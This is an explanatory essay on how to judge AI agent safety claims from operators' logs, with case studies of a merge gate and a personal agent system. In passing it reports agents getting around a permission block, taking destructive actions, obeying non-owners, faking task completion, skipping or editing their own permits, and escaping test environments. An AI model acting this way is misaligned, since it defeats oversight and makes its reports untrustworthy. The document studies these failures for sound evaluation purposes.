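# Judging safety claims from one developer's logs of an autonomous AI system

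## Logs, safety events and the statistics of rare counts

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is software that uses a learned model to act on its own, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or driving a car. The people who run agents often cite their own records as evidence that the agents are safe. They might report that an agent finished a thousand tasks without an incident, or that an automatic check blocked forty dangerous commands. Such claims come from operators ranging from a solo programmer with a hundred runs of one merge check to Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven about 270 million miles. Usually the same organisation builds the system, decides what to record, counts the incidents and chooses what to publish.

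A developer's logs are worth reading because, unlike laboratory tests, they come from real use, but it is easy to conclude too much from them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for grading the trustworthiness of robots and other physical AI systems, warns that a record may show no harm because of light use, cautious operators, patchy reporting or luck. Statistics can quantify the effects of luck and light use but can do much less about patchy reporting.

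### What an operational log contains

An operational log is a record of the actions, alerts, blocks and incidents that occur in ordinary use, kept by a running system and its operator. Logs from coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting site, are a public example. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions, each a single run of an agent on a developer's task. A session log holds the developer's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, a count of the text the model processed, and every tool call with its arguments and result. A tool call is the model's request for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a shell command or edit a file. Sessions with a non-empty log average 45.6 tool calls.

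Even this archive doesn't record which model ran in 25.3% of its sessions, so anyone comparing two models would have to drop those sessions and assume they were similar to the rest. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from automated GitHub workflows that call an agent, includes the agent's visible messages and tool calls. In the cases it presents, though, the logs give only the path and size of the prompt file.

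The operator largely decides what an agent's log contains. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for the fields of such a log, requires the name of each operation and, if the operation ended in an error, the type of error. It marks the model's instructions and the messages it received as "Opt-In". An operator who never opts in will know that an agent ran and whether it failed, but not what it was asked to do. Privacy is a fair reason not to record this information, but the evidence is still missing.

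Law will narrow this freedom only a little. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It names the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risky situations, but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers of other high-risk systems still have to work out which events to log for those purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions, errors) would not be enough, because many serious failures arise from how people delegate to a system and oversee it.

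Counting safety events also requires defining them. A safety event is an occurrence that a stated rule counts as harmful or potentially harmful, such as a destructive command or an unauthorised access. A safety mechanism is anything meant to prevent or catch safety events: a written rule, an automatic check, a monitor or a human approval. In one example from *GH-AWTrace*, an agent tried to publish a summary with a shell command, but a permission rule denied the command. The agent wrote that it would use a different approach, and then reported the summary as published. One operator could reasonably count this as a successful block and another as a circumvention. If the operator doesn't set the rule before counting, the total can vary widely.

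### Three uses of the same record

People use logs to argue that something can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that a safety mechanism makes it rarer. Each claim needs different evidence, so a record that settles one may be useless for another.

One event is enough to show that something can happen. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file systems and shell access, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The team documented eleven cases, including destructive system-level actions and obedience to people who did not own the agent. In one case, an agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Each case shows that such agents can behave this way, but none shows how often they do, because the researchers chose what to target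 and tried hard to cause failures.

The event must have actually happened, and an agent's own account is weak evidence that it did. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. A false report like this in a log can hide a safety event as easily as it can record a success that didn't happen.

A claim about how often safety events happen needs a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Exposure is the denominator of the rate, and operators have some choice in how to count it. The GitHub archive that Richards and colleagues assembled covers 363,624 tasks and 28,487,431 tool calls. One destructive command in that archive would be one event in about 364,000 tasks or one in 28 million tool calls, and the second figure makes the system look 78 times safer. The second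 figure is also more misleading, because many of those calls only view a file or search its text and could not have deleted a database. A fair denominator leaves out such calls, along with any other occasions on which nothing could have gone wrong.

Showing that a mechanism reduces events requires a comparison with runs that lack it. Counting blocked commands is not enough, because some would have done no harm, a person would have caught others, and sometimes the agent reaches the same result another way. Operators can get the comparison by switching the mechanism on at random for half of the runs, or by replaying a past task with and without it to see whether the outcome changes. Testing with seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose, takes less work. It measures how well the mechanism catches planted errors, but not how often it encounters real ones.

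### A clean record: the rule of three

Suppose that each run of an agent has the same probability p of a safety event, and that the runs are independent of one another. The probability that n runs all pass without an event is then (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean record would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

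(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without an event (n) | Exact 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | Rule of three, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% |

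A hundred runs without a safety event are consistent with a rate of one event in every 34 runs. On that evidence, a company running the same agent on 1,000 tasks a day could not rule out about thirty events a day.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) introduced the rule to medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Some surgeons had declared a technique the method of choice on the basis of a single series like these, which Eypasch and colleagues called "premature or even irresponsible". They added that a high bound from a small series is the worst case the data still allow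 and does not mean the operation is dangerous.

A 95% bound can also be wrong about one time in twenty when its assumptions hold. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of what makes multi-step tool tasks difficult, gives an example. For one kind of task, the probability of success was exactly 1 in 70, or 1.43%, but 256 independent trials produced no successes, a result that had a 2.5% chance of happening. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.17%, below the true rate. The study's own interval, calculated by a slightly different method, reached 1.48% and so included the true rate. The study does not treat a zero count as proof that success is impossible.

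*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from a Bayesian standpoint that it is better to be "candid than conservative". It recommends that an analyst state what is already known about the risk, combine it with the data and report the whole resulting distribution, because a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when used in a later decision. This advice is sound when the prior knowledge is public and solid, but with a developer's log, readers may disagree about the prior. Suppose the developer's prior counts as much as 200 earlier clean runs. After 100 new clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1%, compared with 3% from the log alone, and two thirds of the evidence behind the lower figure is the developer's opinion. An outside reader who does not share that opinion has good reason to ask for the bound from the log alone.

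### A few events

Once a log contains an event, the rule of three no longer applies. The usual replacement is the Clopper-Pearson exact interval. For k events in n runs, its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer events would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance.

| Events | 95% interval, 100 runs | 95% interval, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
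| 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 0 to 0.37% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.24% to 7.0% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 3 | 0.62% to 8.5% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.16% to 1.16% |

The upper limit in the top row is a little higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% of error at each end, while the one-sided bound puts all 5% at the top. The intervals are wide and overlap a great deal. An agent with no events in 1,000 runs may be no safer than one with three. If two equally safe agents have three events between them over equal exposure, one of them will have all three a quarter of the time.

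Many published error bars use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that with zero events this formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. In their simulations with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, and find Clopper-Pearson too wide for general use. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because it makes the developer's case slightly harder to prove.

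### Events that nobody found

The calculations so far assume that every event in the exposure ends up in the count. Recall is the share of real events that a detector or search finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. If recall is r, a run yields a known event with probability p × r, so a clean record bounds that product:

(1 − pr)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/(nr)

If a search of 1,000 runs finds no safety events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 0.3%, assuming the search catches every event. The bound rises to 0.6% if the search catches half of all events, and to 1.5% if it catches 20%.

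The operator rarely knows r and has to measure it, for instance with seeded faults. Ten faults are a small sample, so a search that finds all ten may still miss others. The bound on r also has to hold at the same time as the bound from the log. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, has a similar problem with two quantities estimated from one log, and splits the permitted error equally between them. The same split here gives a recall of at least 69% and an event rate of at most 0.53% over 1,000 clean runs. Assuming 100% recall because the search found all ten faults would give a limit of 0.3%.

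Events can also be missing from the logs before anyone searches them. Software engineers have good methods for proving that nobody altered a log after it was written, but these methods can't detect a line the system never wrote. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured this loss on a test rig where a central program kept the true count of actions. The rig replayed recorded agent sessions in runs of about two minutes, and in the main condition a script shut down the two log-forwarding components for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions reached no log at all. One type of log missed 19% of the actions and the other missed 30%.

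Safety events may not go missing from the logs at the same 6.8% rate as everything else. A command that crashes a server may also crash the logging software, so the worst events may be the most likely to go unrecorded. If the rates were the same, the correction would only change 3/n to 3.2/n.

Theodoro also tried to estimate the number of missing actions with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. For example, if one log contains 200 actions and another contains 150, with 120 in both, the first log contains 80% of the actions in the second. If it also contains 80% of all actions, there were 250 in total, and 20 are in neither log. This reasoning holds only if the two logs lose records independently. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs when one of the sources was a record of the end state (what the files, data and outgoing mail looked like afterwards).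 With the two activity logs alone, it did so in 10 runs, because the same outage had affected both logs. In a separate simulation, Theodoro raised the loss by a fifth for only the actions that leave no mark on the end state. The interval then contained the true count 18.7% of the time but was barely wider than before, so the output did not reveal the failure.

### Runs that resemble one another

The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent, but an agent's runs rarely are, because they share a model version, a set of instructions, a code repository and often a user. An outsider can learn much less from a thousand runs of twenty near-identical tasks than from runs of a thousand different tasks.

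Researchers who run trials on whole classrooms or hospital wards have the same difficulty, and correct for it with the design effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. For 1,000 clean runs, made up of 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, the effective sample size is about 513, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 0.58%.

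Repeating the same tasks more times would add little information, because a group of any size m carries no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 20 in this example. Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the information in large groups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect of about 11 for groups of 1,000 observations with a ρ of only 0.01. An operator with one agent, one model version and one set of instructions may have just one very large group.

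A log without events cannot be used to estimate ρ either, because the estimate depends on how outcomes vary within and between groups, and in such a log they do not vary. The operator has to borrow a value from comparable data or assume one, and should state that value in the report.

Even when a test records events, its result can be inconclusive. The 277 runs in Theodoro's test drew on a shared stock of recorded sessions, so they were not fully independent. He estimates the resulting design effect at 2.92, which would make the runs equivalent to about 95 independent ones, but the upper limit on that estimate is 7.51, which would make them equivalent to 37. His main result holds for a design effect of up to 4.05, so the data are not enough to tell whether it is correct.

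### How many runs it takes to show that a mechanism works

Suppose that safety events occur in 1% of runs and that a new check halves this to 0.5%. A developer assigns runs at random to two arms, one with the check and one without, and wants a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the conventional 5% two-sided significance level, the number of runs in each arm is about

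(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005 this is 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 runs in each arm. The developer would expect about 47 events in one arm and 23 in the other. If the runs are related, with the design effect of 1.95 from above, the requirement grows to about 9,100. If the starting rate is 0.1%, it is about 47,000 even for independent runs.

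A hundred runs in each arm would be nearly useless for this purpose. The expected counts are one event and half an event, and in 22% of such experiments there would be no events in either arm, even though the check works exactly as its developer hopes.

Seeded faults are appealing largely because they reduce the number of runs needed. If planted errors cause harm in half of the unprotected runs and the mechanism halves that rate, about 55 runs in each arm are enough to detect the difference. However, seeded faults are less realistic, and it is hard to say how much less, because the person planting them tends to choose kinds that the mechanism's designer also thought of.

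A null result, meaning a test that finds no detectable effect, is informative only if the test could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Two arms of 4,700 runs with 47 events in each would put the true difference within about 0.4 percentage points of zero, which rules out a halving of the 1% event rate. Equivalence tests make this reasoning formal. With only 100 runs and one event in each arm, the test rules out almost nothing, so the result is inconclusive.

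### Selection bias

Larger samples reduce random error but not selection bias, the error that arises when the recorded or reported cases differ systematically from all cases. In a developer's safety record, selection bias can enter through what the system logs, what people find in the log, and what the developer publishes.

The danger in logging is that operators record accidents and little else. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that they also log near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections, since these can reveal a weakness before it does serious harm. Leaving these events out makes the log look cleaner but removes the early warning they provide.

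Searches also bias the count, because people find the events they thought to look for, and find them late. The detection lag is the time between a safety event and its discovery. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of 22 published incidents, includes an Australian case in which the event took place on 18 June. The developer detected it on 11 August, and disclosure followed on 24 September. A count that closed at the end of July would have missed it. The last weeks before a cutoff nearly always look safer than they were, and a developer who reports right up to the present includes exposure for which recall is still low.

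Excluding runs can change a study's conclusion. Theodoro excluded 23 of 300 planned runs, and traced most of them to the test laptop going to sleep or running on battery. His method succeeded in 97% of the remaining runs, which met its target. If all 23 are counted as failures, the success rate falls to 90% and the result becomes "not shown" under his own rule. He had committed in advance to reporting both figures, which few developers do with their incident counts.

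Publication is the last filter. Of the 22 incidents in the *Competing-Hazards* audit, twelve come from evaluations, six from internal tests and only one from deployment. In the other three, an agent got from a training or evaluation environment to services on the public internet. This imbalance more plausibly arises because developers watch tests more closely than ordinary use, and are readier to write about them, than because agents misbehave mainly during tests. For nine of the 22 incidents, the published reports do not make clear whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means. Data releases can be selective too. Richards and colleagues note that SWE-chat, an earlier collection of coding-agent logs, covers only developers who installed a logging tool and chose to commit its records, which tilts the sample toward sessions that went well. Tests in which a safety mechanism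 made no difference can also go unpublished, a pattern that researchers call publication bias.

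## A merge check that caught nothing in a hundred runs

Christopher Meiklejohn, a software engineer, builds Zabriskie, a non-profit social app for live-music fans, almost entirely with AI coding agents. In spring 2026 he made the agents file a declaration with every code change and added an automatic check that rejected any change without a valid one. He removed the check within a month. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) explains that he could not name any change it had caught, and gives the count that convinced him.

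Meiklejohn had tried written rules first. The instruction file for his agents had grown to more than 500 lines, many of them added after a failure. In *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), he describes a date-handling bug that kept coming back after he thought he had fixed it. The agents could also save notes for later sessions, but they still made mistakes the notes warned against, such as pushing code straight to the main version of the app. He said the notes had prevented no mistakes, and decided that software would have to enforce the rules.

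Every change to Zabriskie already went through continuous integration, a set of automatic jobs that build and test the code before it can be merged into the main version. The permit gate was an additional job that required a permit, a small file listing the change's risk level (from R1 to R3 and above), which parts of the code it could touch and which tests the author offered as evidence. From R2 upward, the gate also required a proof file with the output of those tests and a fingerprint of the exact code they ran on. The gate blocked the merge if the permit was missing, if the change went outside its declared scope, or if the proof was out of date or included a failed test. Meiklejohn recounts in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026) that agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times in the gate's first weeks, and that he patched the system after each failure.

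By 21 April the gate was working as he intended, and he looked through the last hundred runs of the automatic jobs, about a week of work. The gate had failed a change four times, each time because one of the tests offered as evidence had failed. The ordinary test jobs had failed on the same changes for the same reason. There were no scope violations and no failures over risk level. All four catches were therefore redundant, meaning that another check also stopped the fault, and the gate had made no unique catches, which are those no other check would have made.

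The extra work the check created was easier to see. Whenever an author brought a branch up to date with the main version, the fingerprint changed and the proof expired. The author then had to rerun the tests to renew the proof, and the ordinary jobs ran them once more. In a busy week this could happen five or six times on one branch. If twice as many changes merge each week and each stays open as long as before, the number of renewals can rise fourfold, because there are twice as many branches and each has to catch up with twice as many merges.

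The gate had also got in the way during an emergency. On 14 April a change with a valid permit, a fresh proof and passing tests left every page of the app blank during a concert. Meiklejohn reversed three releases by hand on the hosting service, because a correction by the normal route would have had to pass the gate and the other jobs, and he did not have ten minutes to spare. The gate had missed the fault because it relied on tests that checked the page only while it was loading, and the page crashed once it had loaded.

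He removed the job, the matching check on developers' own machines and the written rule about permits, but kept the scripts and the old permits. He still thought agents should declare scope, risk and evidence. However, he did not know how to check a declaration against a changing branch without repeating the tests, so he had no replacement.

### What the hundred runs rule out

The gate made no unique catches in 100 runs, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of unique catches at about 3% per run. At Meiklejohn's pace, that would allow up to three unique catches a week, or more than 150 a year. He told readers to "take the sample for what it is", but one week's count cannot support the article's subtitle, which says that the gate "had never actually caught anything".

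The four redundant failures are even weaker evidence. If a share q of all gate failures were unique, the chance of seeing four redundant ones in a row would be (1 − q)^4. This equals 0.05 when q is 53%, so up to about half of the gate's failures could be unique. If the four failures came from only two changes, the limit rises to 78%.

The check's design gives a better argument about these four failures than the statistics do. The ordinary jobs run the same tests as the proof, so a failed proof is almost certain to be redundant. Meiklejohn could have known this without counting anything. The scope and risk checks looked for things the ordinary tests did not, so the four failed proofs are no guide to them. For those checks, the only evidence is that they caught nothing in a hundred runs.

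A hundred runs are also fewer than a hundred independent observations, because correcting a change triggers another run. *Spring Tour Recap* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports 309 merged changes in about a month, some fifty of them on the last day. Without that day, the pace was about 60 a week, so the hundred runs probably covered around 60 changes. If all runs of one change would give the same result, the upper bound is just under 5% per change. That is still about three a week, because a count of zero allows about three events in a window of the same length, whether the operator counts runs or changes.

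The number of runs per change can be much higher. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night in June when about a dozen open changes produced 168 runs. Of those runs, 49 failed, many because of the same few faults in shared test data. At 14 runs per change, a hundred runs would cover only seven changes, and the upper bound would be 35% per change.

The agents were also changing. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* that he used five model configurations in three weeks, adopting the last in the week he removed the gate. Even a firm result about the agents in mid-April would have been weak evidence about those in May.

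### Effects that leave no record

A check can prevent faults without ever blocking anything. An agent that has to declare which files it will touch may keep to them, and it may be even more careful if it knows a check will compare its changes with that declaration. If the check deters every violation, its log will look the same as if nobody had needed it. This problem also applies to Meiklejohn's judgment that the saved notes prevented nothing. He saw every time an agent ignored a note, but he would have had nothing to notice when an agent followed one.

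The hundred runs may also leave out faults that were caught earlier. The matching check on the developer's machine, where someone had installed it, could stop a faulty push before any automatic job started. The author would then correct the change or the permit, and the run that followed would look clean.

The check may have found no scope violations because the agents wrote their own permits, so an agent that strayed outside its scope could widen the declaration. Meiklejohn lists the commit messages from one branch, and they include "sync permit", which suggests that agents sometimes updated permits to match the code. If that was common, the gate neither deterred nor caught much. The log is not enough to distinguish this explanation from deterrence, but the history of the saved permits might show whether agents widened the scope after writing the code.

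The failure counts after the removal don't settle the question either. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) logged 22 notable agent failures in one week and 34 in the next. He removed the gate at about the start of that fortnight, so neither week is a clean baseline. He also used four model configurations and added 52 new narrow checks over the same two weeks. If the underlying failure rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. One of the new checks blocked a push unless the browser tests had run since the latest commit. He wrote it after an agent claimed that its tests had passed when the latest run was an old one from another branch. This check restored a small part of the proof requirement, although the ordinary jobs would still have tested that code.

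### When a check is worth its cost

Meiklejohn proposes asking whether a gate catches failures that other checks miss, and whether passing it is less burdensome than the failures it prevents. If the gate takes C hours a week and a unique catch saves H hours on average, the gate breaks even at C/H unique catches a week. After W weeks without a unique catch, the upper bound on their rate is about 3/W a week. The record alone justifies removing the gate only when that bound is below the break-even rate, which takes more than 3H/C weeks.

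The figures below are invented. They assume that the gate costs ten hours a week in waiting, computing and attention.

| Average saving per unique catch (invented) | Break-even rate | Weeks without a catch needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 a week | 0.6 |
| 10 hours | 1 a week | 3 |
| 100 hours | 1 every 10 weeks | 30 |
| 500 hours | 1 every 50 weeks | 150 |

Meiklejohn had one week, which is enough only for the first row. In general, a single window with no catches is enough to justify removing the check only if an average catch is worth less than a third of what the check cost over that window.

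The average is hard to know because rare, severe catches can dominate it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 catches in a hundred save two hours each and the last one saves 1,000 hours by preventing the loss of user data. The average is then about 12 hours, and more than four fifths of the benefit comes from a kind of catch that a one-week log is unlikely to contain. Severe failures were common on Zabriskie, where Meiklejohn rated 20 of the 56 failures in that fortnight as high severity. He also mentions a database change that silently destroyed some users' attendance records.

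Still, he had good reasons to remove the gate. He was certain it was a burden but not that it helped. The most common failure in his log, 27 of the 56, was an agent claiming something worked when it did not, and a check on scope or risk level would do little about that. The ordinary tests were still in place and had caught everything the gate caught. He could restore the gate from the saved scripts if he was wrong.

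Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. The ordinary tests had missed the blank pages in April, and by June they were failing so often for unrelated reasons that Meiklejohn described them as the incident. Although he could reverse the removal, restoring the gate would not necessarily recover data lost while it was off. He also might not notice that he needed the gate, because once he had removed it, nothing recorded what it would have stopped.

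The case for removing the proof requirement is much stronger than the case for removing the rest of the gate. Nearly all the burden he describes came from renewing proofs, which duplicated the ordinary tests by design. He could have dropped the proofs and kept the scope check. That check compares a list of permitted files with the files a change touches, which should take seconds, and there was little evidence that it was useless. He did not go back to relying on written rules, as the 52 new checks show. In August, Meiklejohn (2026) still argued in *The Safeguards Have to Run* that a written instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce one.

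### What would have told him more

The easiest improvement would have been to have the gate record violations without blocking changes. Agents would still file permits, the job would log each change that went outside its permitted scope, and Meiklejohn could read those changes to see whether they would have done harm and whether another check had stopped them. This would remove most of the delay and leave the emergency route open. It would not measure deterrence, because the agents would still write permits and might take less care once they learned that the gate no longer blocked changes.

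To measure deterrence, the developer would have to require permits for a random half of the changes. Someone who didn't know which changes required permits would then judge whether each one had strayed from its task. If 10% of changes strayed without a permit and 5% with one, he would need about 430 changes in each half, which would take about 14 weeks at 60 changes a week. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would take about three years.

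The upper bound falls slowly as the observation window gets longer. Ruling out a rate above one unique catch a month takes about three months without any. The gate was less than four weeks old when he removed it, so even if it had never made a unique catch, the upper bound would only have fallen to a little under one a week.

Seeding faults would have been quicker. Meiklejohn could have prepared twenty changes that touched files outside their permits or declared too low a risk, then watched which jobs stopped them. This would have shown whether the gate could catch anything the ordinary tests missed. If the gate stopped all twenty, its recall for faults of that kind would be at least 86%, but if the ordinary tests also stopped them all, the gate would have added nothing. He knew the method well. His *Blog archive* lists years of posts on fault injection, the deliberate planting of failures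 in software, and on Filibuster, a tool for doing it. In *Caucus V1* (2026), published two weeks before he removed the gate, he named fault injection as something still missing from the program that coordinated his agents.

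## Twenty-two silent failures in a personal agent system

A clean log can come from a healthy system or from checks that have stopped working. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in which a personal assistant system failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, built the system and runs it on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs follow new research papers, maintain a store of notes and send the owner digests written by a language model. When the study ended on 11 June 2026, Wu had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the whole system follows declared rules.

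In four of the incidents, a language model turned an internal error into believable text. In one, an encoding fault filled a file with error messages instead of notes. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest.

The study included incidents that reached the live system between 9 April and 2 June, involved a period of failure while all indicators were green, and ended with a full postmortem, a written account of the causes. The totals for tests and checks date from the end of this period. On 9 April, Wu counted 692 tests and 36 checks in *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself*, so the early incidents got past far fewer safeguards than those totals suggest.

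### Checks that passed without running

Each of these governance checks is a short piece of code that raises an error if the system breaks a rule. Another program runs the code and records a pass if there is no error. That program read the code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those 67, the program ran empty code, which cannot raise an error, and recorded a pass.

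Wu writes that these checks, 8% of the June total, passed for months without checking anything. That can't have been much longer than two months, because *Why Enterprise AI Needs Ontology Before It Needs More Models* (Wu, 2026) describes building the first 28 checks around 7 April. Only 36 checks existed on 9 April, so at least 31 of the 67 were added later.

In a separate fault, the summary of results counted only checks with the status "fail", but a check that crashed had the status "error". The summary therefore left out crashed checks, and the audit reported that all the rules held.

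The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days and involved backups to an external drive. Over several weeks Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including file ownership, access rules and locks left by disk snapshots. Wu finally found the cause in the operating system's audit log. By default, macOS denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk.

The same restriction had blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, which list open files, access rules and snapshots. When macOS denied them access, they returned nothing, and the diagnostic program recorded the empty output as normal. An empty list of snapshots looks like evidence against a snapshot lock, so it could have led Wu to reject a correct explanation. Wu then changed the tools to record when access is denied.

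A log therefore needs to distinguish a check that passed from one that could not run. In the terms of the first section, an empty check has a recall of zero. The upper bound of 3/(nr) then has no finite value, so even a million passes would not limit how high the failure rate could be.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up published in October, describes more of these faults, found after the study in a review of what each verifier would report if the thing it verified had already failed. A verifier for the audit log returned "ok" when the whole log was gone. A scan for leaked secrets produced the same line whether it had found nothing or had been unable to run. A performance monitor gave passing scores to two metrics that had never been measured.

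### What a planted violation can prove

Wu tests every new check by breaking its rule on purpose, confirming that the check fails, and then undoing the change. This technique, called seeding a fault, exposed the empty checks. When Wu deliberately broke a new rule, its check still passed, and Wu traced the problem to the misnamed field.

Weeks of logs could not show whether the check worked, because a dead check and a working check on a healthy system both pass every day. Breaking the rule once on purpose settled the question, since only a dead check would still pass. A single trial is enough to show that a check of this kind can fire, because it gives the same result every time under the same conditions.

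Wu could have found the problem without testing every check. Because 67 of the 827 checks were dead, planting violations for 35 chosen at random would have given Wu a 95% chance of finding at least one dead check. Since the dead checks shared a cause, finding one could have led Wu to the rest.

The October study also uses the reverse test, which disables a detector to see whether anything else catches the same problems. Wu had built an observer, a program that scans the assistant's output for signs of invented content. For each of six past cases, Wu switched off the one detector meant to catch it, and all six went undetected. Meiklejohn's merge gate would have failed this test for all four changes it caught, because the ordinary tests had also stopped them.

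A planted fault can mislead if the tester puts it in the wrong place. One of Wu's alerts searched a program's output for a message that no language model was available. The alert passed its unit test because the test supplied the message, which the real program had never written. A better test would have cut off the program's access to the models and waited for the alert. Even then, catching a planted fault would not show how many real faults the alert catches.

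Other developers have found similar failures in their own systems. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports ten mechanisms in a memory system for AI agents that its developers had built and connected, but that had no effect or could not be observed working. One was supposed to learn which search methods gave useful results. After 5,657 uses, it had credited all 459 of its options with equal amounts of success and failure, so it had learned nothing. Two components used different identifiers for the same items, so feedback never reached the learner.

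No error had occurred, so a more complete error log would not have helped. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed the cause by running the system with and without the mismatch. With the mismatch, 120 searches changed none of the learner's estimates, but without it, the estimate changed for every option the test had created. They also withdrew two of their earlier published claims about the system.

### The self-audit

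Midway through the study, Wu asked whether the governance checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure. An incident counted as blocked if the new checks scored at least half on the second question.

| Finding | Incidents | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checks could have caught it | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
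| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 | 2% to 40% |
| No existing check covered that kind of failure | 12 of 15 | 52% to 96% |
| Checks added afterwards block that kind of failure | 13 of 15 | 60% to 98% |

These intervals account only for random variation, and they would apply to future incidents only if these 15 incidents were a random sample of the failures the checks will be used to catch.

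The 13-of-15 result is partly circular because Wu wrote the new checks in response to those same incidents, and a check written for a particular failure ought to block it. The project page for *openclaw-ontology-engine*, a software package that grew out of the system, attributes every rule to a real production incident. The result shows that Wu could turn most incidents into checks, which is useful if old faults tend to return, but not how many new kinds of failure those checks would stop. Wu accepts this and describes audits as good at preventing repeats but not at predicting new failures.

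The same problem affects a set of 16 deliberately destructive scenarios, all of which the checks eventually caught. Ten replayed known incidents. The other six probed suspected blind spots, and Wu added checks in response to them before reaching the full score. The first-run score would have been more informative, but Wu says only that it was lower.

A fairer test would measure whether checks written for earlier incidents catch later ones. The 0 of 15 is a poor version of this test because the entry rule almost guaranteed the result. The checks in place before the tenth incident, for example, could include any that Wu had written for the first nine, but if one of them had caught the failure, an indicator would have turned red and the incident would not have counted as silent. An incident could qualify despite a suitable check only if that check was broken or switched off. Any failures the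 checks did catch are among the visible ones, which Wu fixed as routine work and did not write up.

The zero is therefore poor evidence that the checks catch nothing new. In a May post, Wu gave an earlier version of the finding, a 0% prevention rate for "unknown dimensions". If that term means kinds of failure that no rule covered, the rate is zero by definition.

In the October study, Wu tried to measure how well the observer handles new failures. The observer caught all six past cases and missed all four examples of new kinds of invented content. But Wu chose those four because no detector covered them, and the project's rules put any case the detectors miss into the same group. The way Wu sorted the cases therefore determined both scores.

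Real use gives better evidence, although there is little of it. The observer could raise alerts during 12 recorded days in July and August, but it raised none. Following rules of analysis fixed before reading the data, Wu reports the observer's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, as undefined rather than perfect.

The observer also raised no alerts in the following eight weeks. During that time Wu noticed a nightly summary with an invented source rating, and other summaries that drew nearly all their citations from a single month. The rules Wu had registered for the earlier period count a failure as a miss if a person finds it first. By that standard, the observer had at least two misses and no catches on live output.

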